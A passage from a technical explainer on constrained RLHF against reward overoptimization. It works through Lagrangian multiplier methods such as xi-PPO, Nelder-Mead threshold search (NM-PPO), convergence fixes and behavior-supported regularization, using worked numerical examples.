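Each µ is a Lagrange multiplier. Training updates the policy to increase L and the multipliers to decrease it. If component 1 is below its threshold, the first bracket is negative, so raising µ₁ lowers L. The update therefore raises µ₁, which gives component 1 more weight in the policy's reward. If the component is above its threshold, µ₁ falls, and at zero the component no longer affects the policy's reward. With an exact target, the multiplier can go below zero, and Moskovitz and colleagues write it as ξ in that case. Because the thresholds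 don't depend on the policy, the policy still trains on a weighted sum of the components, but the weights change during training.

The constructed example from the first section shows what the multipliers find. The best policy there was at a distance of 1.5 in both directions, where the two rewards, 3d₁ and d₂, are 4.5 and 1.5. Suppose training keeps the KL divergence as small as it can while hitting those two values:

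L = −(d₁² + d₂²) + ξ₁(3d₁ − 4.5) + ξ₂(d₂ − 1.5)

For given multipliers, L is largest at d₁ = 1.5ξ₁ and d₂ = 0.5ξ₂. The policy therefore hits both targets when ξ₁ = 1 and ξ₂ = 3. These multipliers give the same 1:3 weighting that worked best among the fixed weights, but here the developer supplies only the thresholds and training finds the weights. Continued training also gives the policy no incentive to go past the best point, because going further increases KL divergence with no benefit.

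Ordinary RLHF often already has one constraint of this kind. In the PPO baseline for the dialogue task, the KL penalty coefficient started at 0.2, rose when the divergence exceeded a target of 0.5, and fell when the divergence was below that target. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that this coefficient behaves like a Lagrange multiplier, and their method extends the same treatment to the rewards.

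### One update, with intent above its threshold

Each round of training starts with the policy writing replies to a sample of prompts. The algorithm estimates a separate advantage for each reward, meaning how much better a choice did on that reward than expected. It then combines them. With intent, METEOR and a reward for staying close to the starting model, the combined advantage is

A = (2 − w₁ − w₂)·A_KL + w₁·A_intent + w₂·A_METEOR

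PPO uses A to update the policy, and each multiplier then moves by

change in ξ = η × (θ − v) × f′(ξ)

where η is a step size. The weight w is not the raw multiplier but f(ξ), where f is a function that keeps it within bounds, and f′ is the slope of f. Moskovitz and colleagues added the bounds because noisy estimates made the multipliers unstable. For minimum requirements they used a sigmoid, which runs from 0 to 1. For exact targets they used the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which runs from −1 to 1.

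Suppose the intent score is 0.52 and its threshold is 0.48, so θ − v is −0.04. Suppose also that the multiplier starts at 0.10 and the step size is 5.

| Weight on intent | With tanh | With sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.10 | 0.525 |
| After the update | −0.10 | 0.513 |
| Lowest possible value | −1 | 0 |

With tanh, a single update makes the weight negative. An intent advantage of 0.5 added 0.05 to a reply's combined advantage before the update and subtracts 0.05 after it, so training now makes such replies less likely and the intent score falls. With a sigmoid, further updates can bring the weight close to zero but never below it, so the algorithm can stop rewarding intent but can't penalize it. Only the KL term or a conflict with METEOR can then lower the intent score.

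The KL term, which keeps the model close to the starting model, gets stronger in both cases because the three weights always add up to 2. If METEOR's weight is 0.5, the tanh update raises the KL weight from 1.4 to 1.6.

One drawback of the bounds is that a multiplier can get stuck near its limit. At ξ = 3, tanh is 0.995 and its slope is about 0.01, so when a component overshoots, its multiplier changes only about a hundredth as fast as it would near zero. Moskovitz and colleagues found that momentum, which carries over part of each update into the next, also made the weights "sticky", and they kept it low. They measured violations with the rewards a reply earned rather than with value estimates, which were inaccurate early in training and could make a component appear to be on the wrong side of its threshold.

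The bounds can also make a threshold unreachable. In the constructed example, the weight on component 1 must equal the weight on KL, and the weight on component 2 must be three times as large. Since the three weights must add up to 2, they would have to be 0.4 for component 1, 1.2 for component 2 and 0.4 for KL, but no component's weight can exceed 1. Component 2 would stop at a distance of 1.0, and quality would be 4.25 instead of 4.5. Measuring component 2 in units a third as large would solve the problem, so the scale of each reward still matters even though the weights are learned.

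### Four ways to use the same thresholds

If every component has a threshold, training has no reward left to maximize. If one component served as the main reward, training could overoptimize it without limit. Moskovitz and colleagues prefer to maximize negative KL divergence, which is highest when the policy is identical to the starting model. Gao and colleagues had compared KL divergence to a resource that a policy uses to gain reward, and this objective uses as little of it as possible. The thresholds stop the policy from staying at the starting model. Many policies may have the same two average scores, and the KL objective selects the one closest to the starting model.

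| Method | Main objective | Condition on each component |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-SAT | Get close to the targets | Penalty for squared distance from the threshold |
| µ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model | At least the threshold |
| All-PPO | Maximize the weighted sum | At most the threshold, with a limit on KL |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model | Exactly the threshold |

PPO-SAT has no learned multipliers. Its reward is −α₁(r₁ − θ₁)² − α₂(r₂ − θ₂)², and the developer still has to choose the weights α. The published formula also applies the penalty to each reply's own score, which is a problem on this task because an intent score can only be 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.48, the penalty is 0.52², or 0.270, for a matching reply and 0.48², or 0.230, for a non-matching one. The aim is for 48 percent of replies to match, but the penalty is smallest when none do, so it weakly discourages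 matching. Applying the penalty to the batch average would avoid this.

µ-PPO sets only minimums, yet it can still limit overoptimization. Once both components reach their thresholds, the main objective gives the policy no reason to raise them further. A component can overshoot if it rises along with another that is still below its threshold. To illustrate, change the constructed example so that component 2's reward is d₂ + 2d₁. Moving 1.5 in the first direction satisfies component 1 and raises component 2's reward to 3, twice its threshold. µ-PPO would stop there, at a KL divergence of 2.25. ξ-PPO would also move −1.5 in the second direction to bring component 2 back to 1.5, which doubles the KL divergence. The extra expense is worthwhile only if the overshoot does harm.

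All-PPO seems the most natural way to raise each reward without raising it too far. The difficulty is that its objective pushes every component up while a constraint pushes it down. Moskovitz and colleagues call such objectives "paradoxical".

### Results on the dialogue task

µ-PPO and ξ-PPO had the highest ground-truth scores over 128,000 training steps, averaged over five random seeds, and ξ-PPO was slightly ahead at the end. All-PPO did worse than both. The curves for all the methods, including ordinary PPO, fall between about 0.58 and 0.70 on the scale built from the six automatic metrics, so the differences are modest.

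The component scores behaved roughly as intended. ξ-PPO came close to both thresholds. All-PPO stayed below them, so exceeding them can't explain its failure. µ-PPO's intent score kept rising past its threshold, which Moskovitz and colleagues suggest may explain why it finished slightly behind ξ-PPO. This overshoot could come from the intent score's correlation with METEOR or from a sigmoid weight that never quite reaches zero.

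Ordinary PPO and PPO-SAT each had ten runs for choosing fixed weights, the same number used to locate the proxy points. The best weights for PPO were 1.0 on intent and 0.5 on METEOR. The budgets were equal in training time, but the fitted surface used 200 ground-truth measurements, while choosing the best of ten finished runs needs only ten. PPO's search also varied only the two weights. Including the stopping time would have made it a stronger baseline, since early stopping is the simplest defense against overoptimization.

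Moskovitz and colleagues tested whether the learned weights depend less on the planned duration by training PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three seeds and the settings they had tuned for the shorter runs. ξ-PPO was more stable, as expected, since it aims to hold each reward at a threshold. But one of its three runs became unstable at about twice the original length, when METEOR fell below its threshold and the ground-truth score dropped with it.

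The thresholds in the main experiments, 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR, are the joint proxy point, not the peaks from the single-reward runs. The paper lists them under its symbols for the joint point, and its two-stage algorithm passes that point to constrained training. This is consistent with the METEOR plot, where the ground-truth score starts to fall before the plot ends at about 0.23, so METEOR's separate peak must be lower. In a direct comparison, ξ-PPO scored higher with the joint thresholds than with the separate ones.

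Moving the thresholds by 10 percent in either direction made the final result worse. With lower thresholds, about 0.43 and 0.21, the ground-truth score rose faster at first because the policy reached its targets sooner and could begin reducing its KL divergence, but the score levelled off lower. With higher thresholds, about 0.53 and 0.25, training ignored the KL reward and overoptimized both components. This can happen because the weight on KL in the combined advantage is 2 − w₁ − w₂. If the policy can't reach either threshold, w₁ and w₂ both climb towards 1 and the KL weight falls towards zero, which turns the method into the unconstrained training it was meant to replace.

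When both thresholds move together, this test puts the best values within 10 percent of the estimate. It doesn't show whether one threshold matters more than the other.

### Why the weights oscillate

Averages over seeds can make constrained training look more stable than it is. In the individual runs that Moskovitz and colleagues plotted, All-PPO's multipliers and component scores oscillated. ξ-PPO's METEOR multiplier did too, but with long stable periods in between. The researchers report that the oscillation is worse for thresholds in the middle of a reward's range, which is where a proxy point usually is. There is some doubt about how All-PPO worked, because the published settings list a sigmoid for it, while the oscillation plot in an earlier version of the paper has an axis labelled tanh.

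The Lagrangian suggests why All-PPO is especially prone to this. Without the KL limit, the part that depends on the policy is (α₁ − µ₁)v₁ + (α₂ − µ₂)v₂. At the solution, each multiplier equals the fixed weight it opposes, so both brackets are zero and every policy scores the same. The policy then raises a component if its multiplier is slightly too small and lowers it if the multiplier is slightly too large. In ξ-PPO, the KL objective gives one particular policy the best score, which damps this movement.

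Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain the undamped case with a problem in which x is adjusted to raise the product xy and y is adjusted to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. At each step, x moves in proportion to y and y moves in proportion to −x, so the pair circles the solution instead of approaching it. With steps of finite size, the pair also drifts outwards. For a step size of 0.1, its distance from the solution grows by about 0.5 percent per step. A pair that starts at distance 1 is at distance 1.64 after 100 steps, although the average of its first 100 positions, including the start, is only 0.26 from the solution.

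This is why the standard theory guarantees convergence only for the average of the successive policies and multipliers. Even that guarantee assumes that training can directly choose how often the policy visits each state and takes each action. Training a neural network changes those frequencies indirectly, through its parameters, so the problem is no longer convex and the proof doesn't apply. For general policy classes, Moskovitz and colleagues cite a bound under which the average constraint violation shrinks as 1/K^(1/4) over K iterations, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many iterations.

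Developers can't easily deploy an average policy, because averaging the parameters of several networks doesn't average their behavior. They could save many checkpoints and choose one at random for each conversation, but if half scored 0.38 on intent and half scored 0.58, every user would get a policy far from the threshold even though the average was exactly 0.48. In practice, developers deploy the last checkpoint, which could be at any point in the cycle.

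### Later remedies

Li and colleagues stabilize the last iterate with optimistic updates, which use a prediction of how the other variable will change. In their implementation, the multiplier's update uses twice the current gradient minus the previous gradient. If both variables in the xy example use this rule with the same step size, the distance after 100 steps is about 0.61 instead of 1.64, and it keeps shrinking.

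They prove that optimistic updates converge to the solution at a geometric rate when training can set the probability of every answer directly. For a neural network, they prove convergence to a region around the solution, whose size depends on the errors in each update. The proof also assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare. That assumption is reasonable for minimum requirements, but no policy can satisfy an exact target with room to spare, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover ξ-PPO.

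Their experiments are designed to make the standard method fail. The smaller one has two possible answers, a limit of 0.3 on the probability of the first, and a KL coefficient of 0.05. With step sizes of 0.6, the standard updates diverged and the optimistic ones converged. A linear approximation near the solution suggests that standard updates would also converge there if both step sizes were below about 0.24. In the larger experiment, Li and colleagues trained a version of Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to be helpful subject to a minimum safety score, again using large step sizes. The optimistic version satisfied the constraint and scored better than the standard version on both helpfulness and safety. The same models supplied the training rewards and scored the final answers, so the experiment is evidence about stability but not about overoptimization.

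Another approach is to let the policy adapt to the current multipliers before changing them. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* reports that methods which update the policy and multipliers together often fail to converge. It alternates between training the policy on the current Lagrangian and adjusting the multipliers. Li and colleagues object that each adjustment requires a long round of training, and that a neural network will still solve each round only approximately. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) analyzes the effect of this approximation. It bounds a policy's constraint violation by the violation at the solution of a slightly smoothed problem, plus an error that disappears as the multipliers approach their values at that solution.

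Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace learned multipliers with a fixed one, λ. They maximize helpfulness minus a penalty, λ × max(cost − limit, 0), where cost is average harmfulness. The penalty is zero within the limit and grows in proportion to any excess. Unlike a squared penalty, it doesn't become negligible near the limit, so a large enough λ can enforce the limit exactly.

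Suppose that, in the constructed example, training minimizes KL divergence plus a penalty of λ for each point by which a reward falls short of its threshold. With λ = 2, component 2 stops at a distance of 1, because going further would increase KL divergence by more than it reduced the penalty. With λ = 3 or more, both components reach 1.5. The penalty is large enough only if λ is at least the largest multiplier that Lagrangian training would have reached, which the developer doesn't know in advance.

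Pandit and colleagues state in a theorem that the excess is at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest absolute reward. The penalized solution can't score worse than the best policy within the limit, so λ times its excess can't be more than the helpfulness it gains. But if rewards run from −R_max to R_max, that gain can be as large as 2R_max, and λ then has to be twice the stated minimum. The stated minimum is correct for rewards between 0 and R_max. In their experiments, Pandit and colleagues used a moderate λ without calculating R_max, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to the trained model. People preferred its answers in about 60 percent of comparisons, but the method also included a new cost model, so the fixed penalty may not fully explain this result.

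A fixed penalty stops the multiplier from oscillating but can cause a smaller oscillation in the policy. The penalty applies in full just above the limit and not at all just below it, so noisy estimates of the average cost will keep switching it on and off. A very large λ makes each switch more disruptive.

### Floors and ceilings

Nearly all of this later work sets floors, meaning minimum levels that a component must reach. *L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues) requires the harmlessness reward to be at least a chosen value. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues) maximizes reward while keeping expected cost at or below a limit. Because cost measures harm, this upper limit on cost is a floor on safety. Li and colleagues use the same kind of cost model and reverse its sign to get a minimum.

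Unlike a safety floor, a ceiling at a proxy point limits a score that developers want to be high, because the score becomes misleading above that level. With only a safety floor, the safety multiplier can fall to zero once the cost model rates the policy as safe enough, and training continues to maximize the helpfulness reward with only the KL penalty as a restraint. If that reward is a flawed measure, the policy can overoptimize it while satisfying every constraint.

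*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) reverses the usual roles by maximizing safety with a floor on helpfulness. In an experiment with two candidate answers per prompt, training raised the helpfulness score from −0.8867 to −0.6479, just short of the floor of −0.6473. The safety score, which had no ceiling, rose from −1.90 to −1.60. Both scores come from learned reward models, and we cannot tell from them whether the safety score rose past the point where it was still a good guide.

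The same paper gives a formula that helps explain why it is hard to hold correlated components at separate thresholds. When training can set answer probabilities directly, a small increase in one component's multiplier changes another component's average in proportion to the covariance between them. If the two always rise and fall together, only their combined weight matters, and no choice of multipliers can change one without changing the other. It may then be impossible to meet two exact targets, but training can still meet two minimums by overshooting one of them.

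The choice of limit should depend on the kind of failure. A flawed component needs a ceiling because its score stops being informative. When a valid component displaces another, a floor under the displaced one is usually more direct. For example, if rewarding brevity makes answers less correct, a minimum level of correctness protects what the developer cares about, however brief the answers become. The right ceiling on brevity would depend on how much correctness is lost with each word cut, which may change as the policy improves. The floor works only if the correctness score is reliable. Later experiments on brevity and speed rewards provide a harder test of this reasoning.

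Floors and ceilings in these methods apply to averages. Wei and colleagues note that requiring every possible answer to stay within a cost limit makes the problem hard to solve with neural networks, so most work limits the expected cost instead. The dialogue thresholds also apply only to the average, so individual replies can fall far from them. A policy whose replies score 0.06 on METEOR half the time and 0.40 the other half averages exactly 0.23. ξ-PPO would treat METEOR as on target, although half the replies are far above the level where a higher score is supposed to stop helping.

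## Searching for the limits within a single training run

Constrained training needs thresholds, and finding them took most of the computation in the dialogue experiment. Moskovitz and colleagues did ten preliminary runs of 128,000 steps each to fit their surface before starting the final run. They also tried NM-PPO, which adjusts the thresholds while the policy trains. It takes one run of 256,000 steps, less than a fifth of the total for the two-stage method.

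| Method | Training steps | Processor hours | Elapsed hours with ten processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten preliminary runs, then a final run | 1,408,000 | 88–110 | 16–20 |
| NM-PPO | 256,000 | about 20 | about 20 |

The search saves computation but not necessarily time. The ten preliminary runs don't depend on each other, so a developer with ten processors can train them all at once. NM-PPO has to try its thresholds in sequence, because each new choice depends on the scores of the earlier ones.

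### Moving a triangle of thresholds

The aim is to find the pair of thresholds that produces the policy with the highest ground-truth score. A developer can't calculate how that score would change if a threshold moved slightly, and each measurement takes thousands of training steps. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore used the Nelder-Mead method, published in 1965, which only compares scores. Most iterations need just one or two new measurements, according to *Nelder-Mead algorithm* (Singer and Nelder, 2009).

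A pair of thresholds is a point on a plane, with intent on one axis and METEOR on the other. The method starts with three such points, which form a triangle, and measures the score at each. It then tries to replace the worst point with a better one, and repeats. Let m be the midpoint between the best point and the middle-scoring one. There are four possible moves:

- **Reflect:** try the point r, which is as far from m as the worst point is, but on the opposite side. If r scores higher than the middle point but no higher than the best, it replaces the worst.
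- **Expand:** if r scores higher than the best point, try a point twice as far from m in the same direction. The better of the two replaces the worst.
- **Contract:** if r doesn't score higher than the middle point, try the point halfway between m and the worst point. Keep it if it scores higher than the worst.
- **Shrink:** if contraction fails too, move the middle and worst points halfway towards the best and measure both again.

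These rules maximize the score. The comparisons in the published pseudocode are reversed, as in the usual textbook version for finding a minimum, so copying them literally would favor thresholds with low ground-truth scores. Singer and Nelder also describe a second contraction, towards r, for when r scores between the worst and middle points.

The following thresholds and scores are invented to show one reflection.

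| Point | Intent threshold | METEOR threshold | Ground-truth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Middle | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Worst | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Midpoint m | 0.45 | 0.205 | not measured |
| Reflected | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| Expanded | 0.51 | 0.255 | 0.64 |

Going from the worst point to m adds 0.03 to the intent threshold and 0.025 to the METEOR threshold. Adding the same amounts again gives the reflected point, (0.48, 0.23). Its score of 0.70 is the highest so far, so the method next tests an expanded point further in the same direction. That point scores only 0.64, so the reflected point replaces the worst.

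The worst point in the new triangle is (0.43, 0.21), and its reflection is (0.52, 0.22). If the reflection scores 0.62, the method contracts and tries (0.4525, 0.2125) instead. The triangle moves quickly while scores keep improving and gets smaller around a peak.

### Trying a pair of thresholds

For each proposed pair of thresholds, NM-PPO trains the policy with ξ-PPO, which raises or lowers each component's weight to bring its score to its threshold. When the policy reaches both thresholds, the algorithm measures the ground-truth score and uses it to choose the next pair. Training then continues from the current policy.

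Moskovitz and colleagues found that the method needed three practical rules to work well.

The search started from a triangle of threshold pairs near the initial model's intent and METEOR scores, with small random changes. When the starting thresholds came from the whole range instead, the search produced pairs that the policy could not reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score.

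They also limited each trial to one eighth of the run, or 32,000 steps. Without this limit, the policy often spent most of its training on thresholds that were difficult or impossible to reach. If a trial ends before the policy reaches the proposed pair of component values, the algorithm scores the policy at the values it has reached. An unreachable pair can therefore get a high score because the policy stopped at a better pair.

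Finally, they reused earlier scores. If both thresholds in a new pair are within 5 percent of a pair the policy has already reached, the algorithm returns the old score without further training. This avoids repeating nearly the same measurement, but it limits the precision of the search. For example, once the policy has reached (0.48, 0.23), a proposal of (0.50, 0.22) gets the same score without a test. Around that point, the algorithm treats all intent thresholds from about 0.46 to 0.50 as equivalent if the METEOR threshold is also close. That may be precise enough here, since the earlier threshold test detected a loss only for changes of 10 percent.

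### What the search found

NM-PPO performed well in a single run, and its triangles generally moved uphill on the surface that Moskovitz and colleagues had fitted from the preliminary runs. Some searches reached the surface's highest point, while at least one ended at a lower peak. Nelder-Mead can't detect a higher peak elsewhere. It can fail even when there is only one optimum, and Singer and Nelder cite smooth, bowl-shaped functions on which the triangle collapses to a point that isn't the minimum.

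A common safeguard is to restart the search from several places. Three full searches would take 768,000 steps, little more than half as many as the two-stage method, but they would need three times as many ground-truth measurements as a single search.

The task may have made the search look better than it is. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the policy could reach only a fairly small region of threshold pairs, so there was a moderate chance that the first triangle already contained a reasonable pair. Comparing the final result with the best of the first three pairs would show how much the later moves contributed. It would also help to compare NM-PPO with an ordinary PPO run that keeps its best checkpoint after the same number of ground-truth measurements. NM-PPO is also judged by the score it uses to select its result, and the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high.

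The search can miss a good region that the policy passes through. Moskovitz and colleagues recorded extra ground-truth scores for their plots, and in one run the score rose to a high level while the policy was moving toward the next pair of thresholds. The algorithm missed this peak because it measures the score only when the policy reaches the thresholds or runs out of time. More frequent measurements would catch such peaks but would use more resources.

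### The policy's history affects the scores

Nelder-Mead assumes that a point has the same score whenever the algorithm measures it, apart from noise. That isn't quite true here, because each trial starts with the policy left by the previous one. Two policies can have the same average intent and METEOR scores but differ in other ways that affect quality.

The constructed example from the first section shows how this can mislead the search. Quality there was highest, at 4.5, when both distances were 1.5. Suppose an earlier trial has moved the policy by 0.5 in a third direction. Moving in this direction changes neither reward but lowers quality by the square of the distance, so the best pair now scores 4.25. A policy without this extra change would score 4.32 at distances of 1.2 and 1.2, so the search would select the worse pair of thresholds.

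ξ-PPO's objective of staying close to the starting model should gradually remove such leftover changes. But the algorithm measures the policy as soon as it reaches the thresholds, which may leave little time for this. Stored scores have the same weakness, because they describe the policy as it was during an earlier trial.

Starting every trial from the initial model would remove the dependence on history but require many more training steps. It would take fewer steps to use the search only to find the thresholds, then train a new policy with them. Together the two runs would take 384,000 steps, about 27 percent of the two-stage method's total. A developer who prefers to keep a policy from the search itself should keep the checkpoint with the best score, since training towards the same thresholds later may produce a different policy.

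### More components and costlier measurements

With N components, the method needs N + 1 starting points. Each later move usually takes one or two measurements, though a shrink takes N. These counts grow much more slowly than the number of coefficients in the fitted surface. But the search may need many more moves as N grows, and Singer and Nelder warn that it can make negligible progress for a very long time while still far from the optimum.

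Limiting each trial to one eighth of the run also becomes a problem with more components, because the run has time for only eight trials if each uses its full allowance. With two components, the first triangle takes three trials, which leaves five for moves. With seven components, the starting points alone would take all eight.

Moskovitz and colleagues later tested three components by adding BLEU as a reward. Averaged over three seeds, NM-PPO scored higher than ordinary PPO, even though PPO was given 15 tuning runs and NM-PPO used a third as many training steps in total. This is encouraging, but BLEU is also one of the six metrics in their ground-truth score, and they mention no change to that score for this test. The added reward therefore measured part of the target directly, which makes this test easier than one that adds another imperfect proxy.

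The ground-truth score in these experiments came from automatic metrics, so it was cheap to measure. With human raters, measuring it would be the main expense. At 300 ratings per measurement, a search with 20 measurements would need 6,000 ratings, a tenth as many as fitting the surface would require. The developer would also have to pause training while people rated each batch.

Small samples may not be enough, though, because a single comparison can decide the next move. Suppose raters approve of 70 percent of one policy's replies and 68 percent of another's. For that difference to be twice its standard error, the developer would need about 4,300 independent replies from each policy. A fitted surface handles noise better because it combines all the measurements. *Nelder-Mead Simplex Modifications for Simulation Optimization* finds that noise can make the simplex method stop too early, because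 misleading scores change the size of the triangle. Measuring the best point again would help show whether its score was lucky, but the rule of reusing nearby scores prevents this.

### Later approaches

Moskovitz and colleagues suggested Bayesian optimization as an alternative to Nelder-Mead. It fits a statistical model to all the scores so far, then chooses the next trial using the model's predictions and its uncertainty about untested settings. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses this method to choose weights that determine how a reward is spread over the tokens of an answer. It runs 25 short PPO trials, each with 80 training samples, and resumes from the best checkpoint so far. Resuming there would also keep a bad trial from spoiling the next one in a threshold search. But the paper tunes weights and doesn't look for the level at which a component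 stops being useful.

Other methods adjust the weights of several rewards during one run. *SAW* (2026) does this using the rewards' own statistics, on the grounds that a reward the policy has already learned varies little between answers, so its remaining differences are mostly noise. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) shifts effort towards the objectives with the most room for improvement. Neither principle identifies a proxy point. If a flawed component still varies widely and has plenty of room to rise, both encourage the policy to keep raising it, even when true quality is falling.

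*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate quality score only to decide when to stop a run. It ends training after two consecutive falls in the score and keeps the best checkpoint. In simulations where most jobs were RLHF runs, measuring quality after every 5 percent of training saved 24 percent of the planned computation, while measuring after every 30 percent saved less than 1 percent. Quality in the simulated overoptimized runs peaked between 55 and 75 percent of the way through, so infrequent measurements left too little time to see two falls. Like any early stopping method, EvalStop can't hold one component steady while another continues to improve.

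*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) updates the reward model with expert feedback during training. When the reward model learned only from numerical scores, the policy overoptimized it within 200 steps of every update. A threshold would therefore need re-estimating whenever the reward model changed.

The same paper offers a calculation that could produce such estimates with fewer resources. For several answers to each prompt, it multiplies each answer's advantage under the proxy reward by its advantage under the expert's score, then averages the products over answers and prompts. Under simplifying assumptions, a positive result means that a little more training on the proxy will raise the expert score. A developer could apply this test to each component separately and stop raising a component when its result reached zero. The paper uses the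 calculation to judge a reward model's quality, so its value for setting thresholds is untested.

No later method appears to estimate a separate limit for each component during training while using fewer ground-truth measurements than NM-PPO. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) returned to separate preliminary runs when it reimplemented constrained PPO for a single learned reward model. It trained PPO several times without a KL penalty, compared the reward with a gold model's score, and chose the most conservative proxy point from those runs.

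## Testing the constraint on a learned reward model

The rewards in the dialogue experiment were a text-matching formula and an intent classifier. Most RLHF instead optimizes a reward model learned from preferences, and its errors are harder to anticipate. Dai, Chen and colleagues tested constrained PPO on such a model in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, as one of five baselines for their own method. The constraint held the reward near its threshold, but the gold score kept changing.

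They trained a gold model, built on Llama3-8B, on 57,000 preference pairs and used it to relabel 30,000 examples. They then trained proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on those labels. The policy was Alpaca-7B.

The constrained baseline was ξ-PPO with a single reward, held at the most conservative proxy point from several unconstrained runs. Dai and colleagues replaced the tanh bound on the multiplier with a simple cut-off at −1 and 1, because their runs had few updates and the multiplier responded too slowly with tanh.

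### One reward value, many policies

Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to set a threshold for where overoptimization begins. A threshold fixes the average reward, and many different policies can earn the same average.

The constructed example from the first section shows how much they can differ. Suppose a single learned reward model combines both movements and outputs only the total, 3d₁ + d₂. Every policy in this table scores 6.

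| d₁ | d₂ | Reward | KL | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.6 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2.1 | −0.3 | 6 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 2 |

The policies at (1.5, 1.5) and (2.1, −0.3) have the same reward and the same KL divergence, but one has five times the quality of the other. Quality peaks at a reward of 6 for a policy that follows the line d₁ = 3d₂, but at 4.5 for a policy that moves only in the first direction. A proxy point from an unconstrained run may therefore be wrong for a constrained run that takes a different path.

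Separate thresholds for the two components would solve the problem in this example, because only one policy has component rewards of exactly 4.5 and 1.5. But a real policy can change in far more ways than there are component rewards, so holding several of them at set values narrows the range of possible policies but still leaves many.

### What minimizing KL divergence should prevent

ξ-PPO's KL objective is a safeguard against this kind of drift, because it favors the policy closest to the starting model. In the table, that is (1.8, 0.6). Once training reaches that policy, it has no reason to leave, and the gold score should settle.

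The safeguard doesn't select for quality, though. The policy at (1.5, 1.5) is better but further away. With one reward, an ordinary KL penalty of the right size would also produce the closest policy. If the multiplier settles at 0.8, the reward has a weight of 0.8 and the KL term 0.2, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.25. The threshold then only sets the size of the penalty. A test with one component can't show the main advantage of the method that Moskovitz and colleagues proposed, which is finding the right balance between components.

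The gold score could have kept changing for several reasons. Training usually reaches the target reward before it reaches the closest policy with that reward, and quality can change between those two points. In the example, with the reward fixed at 6, moving from (2.1, −0.3) to (1.8, 0.6) raises quality from 0.9 to 3.6, while moving there from (1.5, 1.5) lowers it to 3.6. An oscillating multiplier could also keep the policy moving, and Dai and colleagues report the instability typical of Lagrangian methods.

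Their measurements of answer length suggest that the policy had not settled. Length varied more unpredictably under constrained PPO than under any other method they plotted. The KL objective therefore did not stabilize the policy during these runs, but it might have with more updates or a steadier multiplier. The case against the threshold would be much stronger if plotting KL divergence alongside the gold score showed that the gold score kept changing after the reward and the KL divergence had both levelled off.

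There are other reasons for caution. Dai and colleagues say that the gold score continued to change, which is a weaker claim than saying it declined steadily. They were also implementing a competitor to their own method, and they used a modified multiplier and a deliberately cautious target. In the dialogue experiment, thresholds only 10 percent too low reduced the final score. Dai and colleagues leave extending their own method to several reward models for future work. A 2026 experiment with two rewards, covered in the section on brevity and speed, is closer to the setting the constraint was designed for.

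I think the objection holds in principle, even if the experiment is weak evidence for it. A developer who uses a threshold still needs to measure quality after the policy reaches it.

### Where the reward model stops being reliable

Dai and colleagues trace overoptimization to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. To identify such answers, they estimate how likely each token would be in that data, given the prompt and the tokens before it. They call a token unsupported if its probability is zero (in practice, below 0.0001), and an answer unsupported if it contains at least one such token.

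They collected the answers ordinary PPO produced during training and paired each with the starting model's answer to the same prompt. They then checked how often the proxy and gold models scored the same answer higher.

| PPO run | Agreement on supported answers | Agreement on unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% |

Random guessing would give 50 percent. The main text reports only the first run, which has the widest gap, but the difference is clear in all three runs. The share of unsupported answers also grew during training, so the policy produced more and more answers that the reward model scored inaccurately.

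Unfamiliar tokens may not explain the whole gap. Later answers are more likely to be unsupported, but they also come after more optimization, which favors answers that the proxy overrates. Length could matter too. If each token had a 0.5 percent chance of being unsupported, about 39 percent of 100-token answers would contain at least one unsupported token, compared with 87 percent of 400-token answers. PPO's answers grew almost to the maximum length, so the unsupported group probably contains more long answers, and a reward model that overvalues length would score them less accurately for that reason alone.

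### Penalizing unsupported tokens

Their alternative, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), discourages the policy from using unsupported tokens. The reward model can still predict the next token, so it can supply both a score and an estimate of how well its training data support each token.

BSPO then changes how it trains the network that PPO uses to estimate future reward. The network learns from the usual target after a supported token, but after an unsupported one its target is a fixed value below anything a normal answer could earn (−15 in the main experiments). This lowers the estimated value of choosing unsupported tokens, so training makes them less likely.

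A KL penalty, by contrast, applies to any departure from the starting model. If the policy raises a token's probability from 1 to 90 percent, the penalty for using that token is log 90, or about 4.5, times a constant. BSPO adds no penalty of its own if the training data support the token, so the policy can move far from the starting model as long as it uses supported tokens.

Dai and colleagues prove that an idealized version of BSPO keeps improving until it reaches the policy with the highest learned reward among those that use only supported tokens. If the reward model is wrong about familiar answers, BSPO will still optimize the error, and the proxy disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of the supported pairs. Checking one token at a time is also a loose test of familiarity. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.001, passes at every step, although the whole answer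 has probability 10⁻³⁰⁰.

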